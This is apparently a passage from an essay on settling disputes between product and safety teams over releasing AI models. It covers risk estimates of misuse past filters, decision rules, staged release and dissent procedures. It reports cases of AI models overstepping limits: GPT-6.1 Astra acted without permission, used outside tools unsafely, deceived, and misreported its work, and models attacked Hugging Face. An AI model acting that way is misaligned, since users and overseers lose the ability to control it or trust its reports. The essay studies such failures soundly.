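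Suppose the improved filter stops all 240 test attacks, but there is a 10% chance each year that somebody publishes a general bypass that works for six months. On research's figures, such a bypass would let 200 attempts through and 20 would succeed, which adds an average of two successful attacks a year, four times the limit. On product's figures, 100 attempts would pass and five would succeed, which adds an average of 0.5 a year and uses up the entire limit before counting any other attack.

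If the company could close the bypass within a week, the two extra attacks a year that research expects would fall to about 0.08. The chance of a general bypass and the time needed to close it should therefore be factors in the estimate. Product staff may be the best judges of the time needed, since they run the service. To estimate the chance of a general bypass, which a fixed list of 300 attacks cannot measure, the company could give several skilled attackers a few weeks to adapt to the filter and see whether any of them finds a method that works repeatedly.

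### What published risk models have found

Researchers have recently begun to publish estimates of AI misuse built from factors like these. Murray and colleagues model nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. To estimate the probability of success, they divide an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and gaining higher privileges, all of which must succeed.

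For one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small businesses, they used a Delphi panel of nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 they had approached. The experts judged how each factor would change if an AI could solve test problems of increasing difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons online and estimated again.

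The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. But these experts disagreed widely even though they had no launch to defend, so a large gap between a product team's estimates and a research team's is poor evidence that either is acting in bad faith.

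The panel also showed how easily mistakes get into an estimate. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI, and seems to have overlooked that starting figure. Anyone comparing the factors one by one would notice the mistake, but in a comparison of totals it would look like optimism. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, but for others there was almost no connection between the two (the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8).

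For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. Where they could compare the two methods, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger, sometimes by more than ten times. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

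This model leaves out safeguards because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier study of one step in a cyberattack on a large company. That study split success into the chance that the attacker gets access to the AI's abilities and the chance of succeeding with that access, but its experts estimated only the second. So neither study gives a figure for the chance of access, which caused most of the trouble in the invented example. A company has to measure that itself, which it can do in days, whereas estimating the number of criminals or their skill takes much longer.

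Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, found a disagreement that comparing totals would have missed. They divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the strongest states. For each class, they estimated the chance that it could launch a destructive worm (a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself) and the chance that it would want to. Multiplying the two gives *p*ᵢ, the chance of an attack from class *i* in a year. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), and multiplying that by the damage gives the expected loss. For example, a 20% chance of a $10 billion attack is an expected loss of $2 billion.

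They asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to imagine an AI that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build the necessary tools. The estimates were very uncertain, with 90% ranges spanning a factor of ten to a hundred. The middle estimates of the experts, the superforecasters and the authors were usually within a factor of ten of each other. But the groups disagreed substantially about which attackers would cause the damage, particularly about how willing states would be and how capable the middle classes of attackers were.

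This matters for a release because the right safeguard depends on the attacker. Respondents generally thought that refusals and filters would mostly hinder less skilled attackers, and many worried that sophisticated ones would steal the model and remove its protections. A product manager and a researcher could therefore agree on the total risk but want different safeguards, such as a better filter or better security against theft. They should compare the factors behind their totals even when the totals match.

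Halstead and Righetti also asked people to estimate the total damage directly, without going through the factors. The middle estimates for a year without further progress in AI were $15 billion among experts and $10 billion among superforecasters. These were about ten times an estimate based on past attacks, and Halstead and Righetti found them implausible. Product and research teams can quickly check their own estimates the same way. If one side's direct estimate is far from the product of its own factors, that side has probably left out a factor or guessed the total.

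These estimates also go out of date quickly. In 2025 the median expert in the worm survey expected AI to reach the imagined ability in 2031, a date that Halstead and Righetti now consider too late, given what Anthropic's Claude Mythos can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. A company that reuses the factors from its last release should check when each one was last estimated.

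### How far opponents change their minds

Scientists who disagree sometimes run a study together instead of attacking each other's work in print. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed this practice, called adversarial collaboration. The evidence suggests that it improves people's understanding of a dispute more than it changes their opinions.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most relevant case, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together for eight weeks in 2023. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants' median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried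 participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason from outside the project, the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. The best shared question they found was whether evaluators would show that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The worried participants mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted evidence of dangerous technologies or of harmful behaviour by real systems.

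Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish a convergent crux, whose answer should on average bring two people closer, from a divergent crux, whose answer should push them apart. A release test can easily be divergent. If the filter stops all 240 attacks, the product team may conclude that the filter is excellent, while the researchers conclude that the attacks were weak. Asking each side before the test how it would interpret that result should reveal this disagreement while there is still time to write better attacks.

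People changed their views somewhat more after a real experiment. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three main tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists overestimated the most and the superforecasters came closest, so subject expertise alone did not make people good at predicting the results.

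Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1% before the trial and covered a notably narrower range afterwards. The forecasters had seen each other's predictions by then, so part of the narrowing may be conformity. The small fall in the median seems reasonable, because laboratory skill is only one step between an AI model and an outbreak, and newer models may help more. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate rose to 0.7%.

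Scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations describe a similar pattern in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They reported in about 34% of their answers that somebody had changed their beliefs, in 24% that nobody had, and in 41% that it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. Learning this can be enough for a company, because it can release a model for the uses in which both teams trust the safeguard, even if neither team admits it was wrong.

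Release disputes should be easier to resolve than arguments about the year 2100, because a company can measure a filter's pass rate in a week. But participants in these studies had no launch date or bonus at stake, so colleagues at an AI company may be slower to concede.

### Invented precision

Multiplying three guesses gives a number that looks more exact than the guesses were. Suppose each of the three factors in the invented example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent. The total could then be wrong by a factor of about seven, so product's revised figure of 0.3 successes a year might mean anything from 0.04 to 2. If all three errors are in the same direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of 27. An estimate of 0.3 therefore isn't enough to show that the risk is below a limit of 0.5. Each side should give a low and a high value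 for every factor and check whether the total stays on one side of the limit.

Extra factors give people more room to adjust the result, even unconsciously. Someone who shifts ten factors by 25% each in the same direction changes the result more than ninefold, though no single estimate looks unreasonable. Halstead and Righetti prefer simple models partly for this reason. Three to five factors are probably enough for most release disputes, with a factor split further only where the two sides disagree strongly.

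A researcher who calls the risk "serious" and a manager who calls it "manageable" are both estimating, but without numbers neither can tell how far apart they are. There is a reasonable case against using numbers at all, since decision-makers may remember "0.3 a year" and forget how little evidence supported it. Numbers are more useful for finding the disagreement than for making the final decision.

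### Missing pathways

The invented example covers only the harm a criminal could do by getting a request past the filter. Somebody could also steal the model, or misuse an account that has unfiltered access for legitimate security work. The model could also cause harm in internal tests with no criminal involved, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. An estimate based only on misuse attempts would have put the risk of that attack at zero.

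Risks from different routes to harm add up, and a good result on one route is not evidence about the others. If theft of the model would lead to an average of 0.6 successful attacks a year, the company is over its limit even with a perfect filter. Before testing anything, each side should name the most important route that the estimate leaves out and give it a rough figure. The other side should then choose one of those routes to investigate. The teams should also leave some margin below the limit, because this process will not catch a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. Murray and colleagues say that catching those would need a different approach from theirs. The teams will have to use their judgement to set the margin, as the factors are of little help in deciding it.

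### Disputes over values

The two teams in the invented example agreed on a limit of 0.5 successful attacks a year. If research had wanted 0.1 and product had accepted two, no number of test attacks would have settled their disagreement. Testing also wouldn't show how many criminals must be blocked to justify refusing a security engineer's harmless request, or whether an attack on a hospital should count the same as one on a bank.

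*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, concludes that people disagree mostly about causes and predictions, and less about morals. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare factors. However, people deciding whether to release a product will find it harder than podcast guests do to avoid the question of how much risk to accept. Halstead and Righetti leave that question open in their own study.

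People don't always notice, or admit, that they disagree about values. One warning sign is an estimate that changes whenever a test result threatens the conclusion. Suppose research accepts the 3% pass rate but then raises its estimate of misuse attempts from 400 to 1,600, which brings its total back to near five a year. Somebody should ask what new evidence prompted the change. They should ask the same of a product team that lowers its estimate of criminals' competence the day after a bad result. If there is no new evidence, whoever changed the estimate is probably defending a view about how much risk is acceptable. More tests won't help then, and the question should go to whoever has the right to decide it, along with both sides' figures and the reasons for them.

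## Deciding when the disagreement remains

In the invented example, the product and research teams narrowed their disagreement by testing the filter together, but product still expects 0.3 successful attacks a year and research expects 1.2. The company's limit of 0.5 lies between the two estimates. If there is no time for more tests, someone with the decision right has to settle the matter, which is called adjudication. The company should assign decision rights and choose the rule for adjudication before anyone writes an estimate.

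### Six rules and two estimates

The table applies six rules to the two estimates, with a separate row for each of two kinds of average.

| Rule | Result with 0.3 and 1.2 | Behaviour it invites |
|---|---|---|
| One executive decides | Depends on the executive | Private lobbying |
| A committee chair decides | Depends on the chair | Fights over seats and the agenda |
| Two signatures, one from each team | Blocked | Pressure on whoever refuses; trading of favours |
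| Arithmetic mean | 0.75, blocked | Exaggerated high estimates |
| Geometric mean | 0.6, blocked | Exaggerated low estimates |
| The stricter assessment prevails | 1.2, blocked | Inflated estimates; keeping cautious people out |
| An outsider breaks the tie | Depends on the outsider | Extreme positions, if the outsider tends to compromise |

The choice of average can decide the outcome, so averaging is less neutral than it looks. Here the arithmetic mean (half the sum of the two estimates) is 0.75 attacks a year, and the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together) is 0.6. Both are over the limit. If research had estimated 0.8 instead of 1.2, the arithmetic mean would have been 0.55 and blocked the release, while the geometric mean would have been 0.49 and allowed it. The arithmetic mean is the better choice when the limit refers to an expected number of attacks. If each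 team is equally likely to be right, the expected number is halfway between 0.3 and 1.2 attacks a year, which is 0.75.

Both averages reward exaggeration. Under the arithmetic mean, any estimate above 1.0 blocks the release even if the other team's estimate is zero, so research can veto a release by giving a high enough number. The geometric mean is easier for product to manipulate. If product lowered its estimate from 0.3 to 0.2, the mean would fall to 0.49, and nobody could show that 0.2 was dishonest, because a figure based on three rough guesses could easily be off by more than 0.1.

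With five or more estimates, a company can use the median, which is less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose five people put the risk at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 2. If the last person says 20 instead, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.82 to 4.42, while the median stays at 0.4. But the result depends on who is on the panel, and the median gives the person who ran the decisive test no more weight than anyone else. The median does not help when there are only two estimates, because it equals the arithmetic mean.

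Letting the stricter assessment prevail suits a company that fears an unsafe release much more than a delay. This rule encourages inflated risk estimates more than the other rules do, since a researcher who wants to stop a model only has to write a number above 0.5. Product staff have little reason to prepare a careful estimate that can't affect the result, and a strong reason to keep cautious people out of the assessment. The rule also becomes stricter as more people take part. At the one-in-ten error rate assumed earlier for two signatories, five independent assessors would hold back 41% of safe models (1 − 0.9⁵). The company can discourage inflated estimates by accepting only those that people broke into factors before the shared test, and by requiring a stated reason for any later change.

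A single executive can consider things that a formula leaves out, such as whether research has a better source for its figure for criminals' skill. But the two estimates limit what a reasonable executive can conclude. If *p* is the chance that product is right, and research is right otherwise, the expected number of attacks is 0.3*p* + 1.2(1 − *p*). This is 0.5 or less only if *p* is at least 78%. An executive who approves the release must therefore believe that product is at least three and a half times as likely to be right as research, and should have to explain why in writing. Without that requirement, a product lead who talks to the chief executive every day has a large advantage over a researcher who sends one memo.

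A committee chair hears both sides in the same room, which leaves less opportunity for private lobbying. However, the chair controls the agenda and can ask the committee when to launch instead of whether to launch. If the chair usually follows the majority, both teams will put more effort into getting seats on the committee than into the evidence.

Requiring two signatures blocks the release here if each signatory sticks to their own team's estimate. The weakness of this rule is deadlock, for which Anthropic's policy has no procedure. Each day the launch slips, colleagues press only the person who refused to sign. If the same two people decide many releases, one may also approve this model in return for a delay to the next. The company should state in advance that a missing signature means no release, and how many days may pass before the question goes to the board.

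If the company brings in an outsider, it is better to ask them directly whether the risk is below 0.5, and why. An outsider who may choose any figure will often settle near the middle, which gives each team a reason to start from a more extreme position. Arbitrators in American baseball salary disputes must choose one side's offer, which encourages both sides to make reasonable ones, but that rule would work badly for a release. An outsider who believed the true figure was 0.55 would choose product's 0.3 as the closer estimate, and so approve a model they thought was over the limit.

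Some people think an outside body should always decide. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether the public gets its potentially dangerous product. An outside body would have no revenue at stake, but it would need staff who can judge the tests, full access to unreleased models and the power to enforce its decisions. In August 2026, Axios described the US government's review of new models as voluntary, and the government had not published the details.

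For most companies, the best arrangement is probably to pause the launch for a fixed period, say two weeks, if one team's estimate is over the limit, and then have one named executive decide in writing. The research team can gain time with a high estimate but cannot block a model forever. If the company could not withdraw the model after release, it should also require a second signature. This arrangement would delay some harmless models by two weeks.

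### Options between release and refusal

The executive usually has several options between releasing the model as planned and not releasing it at all. The right one depends on what the two sides disagree about.

Limited access is suitable when the teams disagree about who will use the model, or about whether it will help defenders more than attackers. In the example, with a 3% pass rate and the research team's estimate of a 10% chance of success, the limit allows about 166 misuse attempts a year. If identity checks prevented 60% of the 400 attempts the research team expects, 160 would remain and both teams could accept the release.

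OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in this way. It first slowed the release to expand its safety tests, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 3 September it offered the model to a limited number of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days, but kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Limiting access helps much less when the danger lies in the model's own behaviour, because a model can also ignore a trustworthy customer's instructions.

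An added safeguard suits disagreements about whether the existing protections work, or about things that nobody can measure soon, such as the number of criminals. A strong enough safeguard makes those unknowns irrelevant, as the improved filter does in the example. For Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it had flagged as high risk. The safeguard has to be working before the release, because otherwise research has given up its objection in return for only a promise.

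In a staged release, the company gives the model to some of its customers first and adds the rest if nothing goes wrong. This suits disagreements about how people will use the model, if the company can observe that use. Suppose a third of customers get the model for three months, and misuse attempts fall in proportion. Research would expect about 33 attempts and product about 17, so a count from the monitoring system would probably show which estimate is closer. A count near 33 would raise product's estimate to 0.6 a year, putting both teams' estimates over the limit. A count near 17 would lower research's estimate to 0.6, and a slightly better filter would bring it under the limit.

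Seeing no successful attack in those three months would be almost no evidence that the researchers were wrong. Product expects 0.025 successful attacks in the period and research expects 0.1, so the chance of seeing none is about 98% on product's figures and 90% on research's. Each stage also has to last long enough for the company to learn something from it. The few days between Astra reaching its first users and its paying customers might have revealed a technical fault, but were unlikely to reveal a pattern of misuse.

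A fixed expiry suits disagreements about the future, such as how soon somebody will find a general way around the filter. The company approves the release for, say, six months, after which the approval ends unless someone makes the case for renewing it. Without an expiry, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to withdraw the product. European drug regulators give medicines with incomplete evidence a conditional authorisation, which lasts one year at a time. American rules for accelerated approval had no such expiry. In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the manufacturer run a further trial. The trial found no benefit in 2019, but the agency did not withdraw the approval until 2023.

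New evidence about an AI model can arrive within weeks. OpenAI said when it released Astra that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published simulations in which Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two sets of tests may have measured different things, and an approval with an expiry date would require someone to check. An expiry date is hard to enforce once customers depend on a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained.

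A short delay makes sense when the teams disagree about a single fact that a test can settle, as when Anthropic spent ten days on the biology results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The decision should specify the test, who will run it, the date it ends and what the company will do after each possible result.

Delays tend to go on indefinitely when no one has named the test that would end them. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* reports that OpenAI first delayed a sexually explicit mode for ChatGPT amid an internal debate over whether to scrap it, then halted it indefinitely. Some employees and investors were worried about minors and emotional dependence. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of intimate chats, for which hard data were lacking. That may well have been the right decision, but because OpenAI gave no date and no result that would revive the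 project, the halt amounted to a refusal, and staff could plan accordingly.

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot use staged access or an expiry, because anyone can keep a copy. Its remaining options are to delay the release and to build safeguards into the model. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that in the summer of 2025 Sam Altman postponed such a release for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests. OpenAI published the weights that August.

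If the two sides want different limits, a partial release may satisfy both for a while, but the executive should still choose the limit openly rather than hide the choice in a technical condition.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld despite improvements

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not do so. OpenAI was already under scrutiny over the July attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack involved an unnamed model, which OpenAI deactivated, and that GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

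Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. According to the passage quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment and on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes use outside tools even where that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

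NDTV Profit reports that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. This improvement may be connected to the regression in scope, because a model that persists through obstacles may also act without permission. Jain said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that the right balance between persistence and limits is still hard to find.

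Jain's explanation implies that a model must meet a separate minimum for each quality, so one failure is enough to stop a release. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work, and its gains elsewhere did not make up for that. A product manager who averaged the model's scores might have concluded that it was better overall. Separate minimums are a good rule for honesty in particular, because users can't easily check what an agent did and will give a more capable one more to do.

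OpenAI had other models to sell, so the decision hurt its business less than press coverage implied. GPT-6 Astra was already available. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026), the company released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, which came close to GPT-6 Astra's performance at a fifth of the price per unit of text. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Sol violated explicit limits less often than GPT-6 Sol. Withholding a model is easier when customers can buy a close substitute, which is a reason to develop more than one candidate at a time.

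Almost nothing is publicly known about the internal debate, including whether Jain, the Safety Advisory Group or Altman made the decision, and whether anyone on the product side objected. The public accounts also don't mention whether the company considered a limited release, or a change to the product that would make the model ask permission before using an outside tool. Such a change might have dealt with the overreach but not with the inaccurate reports. Reece suspects that OpenAI arranged the interview to lower expectations before the conference. That is a guess, but the only detailed explanation did come from the company. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), an AFP report, quotes a statement in which Jain said that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users but did not specify what that bar is.

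The next release makes OpenAI's standard for release harder to identify. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping its predecessor, GPT-6.1. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. OpenAI therefore accepted a regression in how the model communicates with users, and problems in the same general area had helped stop GPT-6.1. The later regression may have been much smaller, and OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring and restricted the more permissive versions of the model. Without figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot tell whether the company applied the same standard both times. Staff would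 need to know, because otherwise the product team cannot tell what the next model has to achieve.

### Bard: a changed risk review

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, under pressure from the success of ChatGPT. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, New York Times, 2023) reported that two Google reviewers had recommended against the imminent release in a risk evaluation. According to the article's sources, Jen Gennai, who directed the responsible innovation group, removed that recommendation and played down the risks. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, Bloomberg, 2023) similarly reported that Gennai had overruled an evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

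Gennai described it differently, telling the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. Gennai had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the document. Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision belonged to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who received the analysis and approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

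The evaluation is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes made it more accurate. A manager may correct a subordinate's mistakes, and a company may reasonably ask its reviewers to describe risks and leave the recommendation to others. However, the reviewers should know these rules before they start writing. When a manager changes their conclusion, senior leaders should also receive the original and the manager's reasons for changing it. Otherwise the leaders may believe that the reviewers and their manager agree, and miss a disagreement that matters to their decision.

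Google's defence also depends on how limited the launch was. At first, people in the United States and Britain had to join a waiting list. In May, seven weeks later, Google dropped the list and opened Bard in about 180 countries, still calling it an experiment. A staged release is a good answer to reviewers who think a product is not ready, but only if the company decides what it must learn before opening the product to everybody. Google did not publish any such criteria for Bard.

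### Meta's chatbots and minors

In January 2026 a New Mexico court made public a filing by the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who was suing Meta over harm to children. The filing quotes internal messages from early 2024, when Meta was launching chatbots that could act as companions. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by" its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable guardrails. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) gives a detailed account.

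Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that creating romantic chatbots with under-age personas for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Other employees wanted parents to be able to switch the chatbots off. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether Meta really wanted its products to become known for sexual conversations with teenagers.

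Zuckerberg's reported answers were mixed. One employee said he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers and stop adults from using under-age characters for romance. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress choice and non-censorship. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that leaders of the AI group had refused, calling it Zuckerberg's decision.

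Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the attorney general was cherry-picking documents to paint an inaccurate picture. He said even those documents clearly showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-age chatbots for romance. Newsmax notes that the documents cited in the filing include nothing Zuckerberg wrote. A jury later awarded the state $375 million, and a judge added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The verdict concerned Meta's concealment of its apps' harm to mental health, so it does not settle what happened over the chatbots.

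The messages are reasonably good evidence that safety staff objected and did not get parental controls at the time. They are weaker evidence of Zuckerberg's reasons, which they report second-hand. This problem is common when one executive decides and others relay the decision. The staff who objected could not tell whether Zuckerberg had considered and rejected their argument or had heard only the AI group's summary. A signed paragraph from Zuckerberg giving his reasons would also have protected Meta, if the company's account is right.

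The dispute was largely about values, specifically how much freedom to give users and how much control to give parents, so more testing would not have settled it. But parental controls were an option between an unrestricted launch and a ban. Meta announced such controls in October 2025, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. The controls were evidently possible to build, although Meta's later actions do not show what they would have cost in early 2024.

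### Signs of sham adjudication

Adjudication is a sham if the outcome was fixed before anyone heard the objection. Outsiders can rarely prove this, and sometimes attendees can't either, but some signs are visible in the meeting papers.

One sign is that nobody has estimated the cost of any option between full release and a long delay. A briefing may include a $20 million loss for a month's delay but no figure for limited access, a better filter or a one-week test. The executive then has to choose between the launch and a large loss, and will usually choose the launch. Before the meeting, someone should estimate the cost, time and remaining risk of at least two alternatives. Rough figures are enough. In the invented example, an hour's work would show that a filter with a 1.25% pass rate satisfies both teams, and the engineers could then estimate how long it would take to build.

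It is also a bad sign if the person who objected was absent from the meeting. Someone else may summarise the objection fairly, but cannot answer questions about it or notice when the executive has misunderstood. It is a worse sign if the objector did not know about the meeting, or if a manager rewrote the objection first. If the objector is ill or asleep in another time zone, they should choose who speaks for them.

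Missing reasons are the easiest sign to check for. An announcement that leadership "carefully considered all feedback" gives no reason, since the company could have said the same about the opposite decision. A real explanation addresses the point the sides disagreed on. For the two estimates here, the executive would have to explain why they believed product's figures for the number of criminals and their skill. A decision not to release the model needs reasons too, because a company can withhold a model for commercial reasons and call it caution. Product staff also deserve to know which objection they have to answer.

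Each of these signs can also appear in an honest but hurried decision. They are much stronger evidence together, especially if the company had already announced the launch date. An executive who wants to avoid the suspicion can write down, before hearing either side, what finding would lead to a refusal. If the executive can't name one, the staff should send the question to the board instead of arguing about it.

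## Formal dissent, appeal and protection from retaliation

In the months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives their concerns about how safely the company was testing its newest models. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no protections.

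This account comes from the two anonymous employees and from messages that the reporters saw. It doesn't establish what else the executives knew or how strong the warning looked at the time. Because the warning came by email, the executives could give the schedule as their answer, and nobody had to record a reason, pass the warning up or look at it again. Formal dissent is meant to prevent this. It is a written objection filed through a set procedure that requires someone else to answer.

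### What the procedure has to do

A dissent procedure should accept a written objection from anyone who worked on the assessment, whether in product or research. It should specify who has to answer and by when, because an answer after the launch is of little use. The objection and the answer should then go to someone above the original decider who can change the decision. The procedure also has to protect the person who objected from retaliation.

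Protection from retaliation matters because the person who objects bears most of the risk, while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one in 20 chance that objecting will get them fired, and that they would then lose $4 million in unvested shares. Their expected loss from objecting is $200,000. If the company could convincingly lower that chance to one in 1,000, the expected loss would fall to $4,000, and far more people would raise doubts they weren't certain of.

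Anonymous dissent, like anonymous written estimates, gives the author little protection in a small team, and the decider cannot ask the author questions. Anonymity is more useful for reporting that somebody hid a result than for making a technical argument about what the result means.

### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but the mission's managers did not pursue the request. Rodney Rocha, an engineer studying the damage, wrote an email calling this decision close to irresponsible but never sent it to the managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its 2003 report that engineers had been required to prove that the shuttle was unsafe rather than, as was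 normal, that it was safe.

NASA's later rules give people like Rocha a defined next step. Under the 2012 edition of its *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements*, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and enter a dissenting opinion. For a dissenting opinion, the two sides write a joint document if there is time. It sets out the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons and consequences, and each side's recommendation. Both sides approve the document, send it to the next level of management, and notify the level above that. In an emergency, they can present the case orally and write it up afterwards.

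The deciding manager must record the decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal one level at a time, up to the head of NASA. The rules direct staff to move quickly but set no deadline. Writing the document together takes more effort than sending a complaint, but it spares the manager from working out which facts are in dispute.

NASA also created separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, following the board's recommendation that an independent body should control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. These authorities report through their own chain of command, and the project does not control their funding. A project manager can accept a residual safety risk only if they formally agree that it is acceptable. If human lives are at stake, the people taking the risk, or their representative, must also consent. An AI company can copy the separate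 chain of command but can't ask everyone a model might harm for consent.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has one procedure for dissent before a decision and another for dissent afterwards. Its management directives call the first non-concurrence. An employee who disagrees with a draft document they are asked to approve can refuse and explain why on a form. The managers responsible for the document respond on the same form, and whoever signs the document must first consider the objection and the response.

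An employee who disagrees with a position the NRC has already adopted can file a differing professional opinion. If the opinion qualifies, a senior manager appoints a panel, usually of three people, including one from a list the employee suggests. The panel investigates and reports to the head of the office concerned, who decides. The NRC aims to finish within 120 days of accepting the case. The employee then has about three weeks to appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, who runs the agency's staff.

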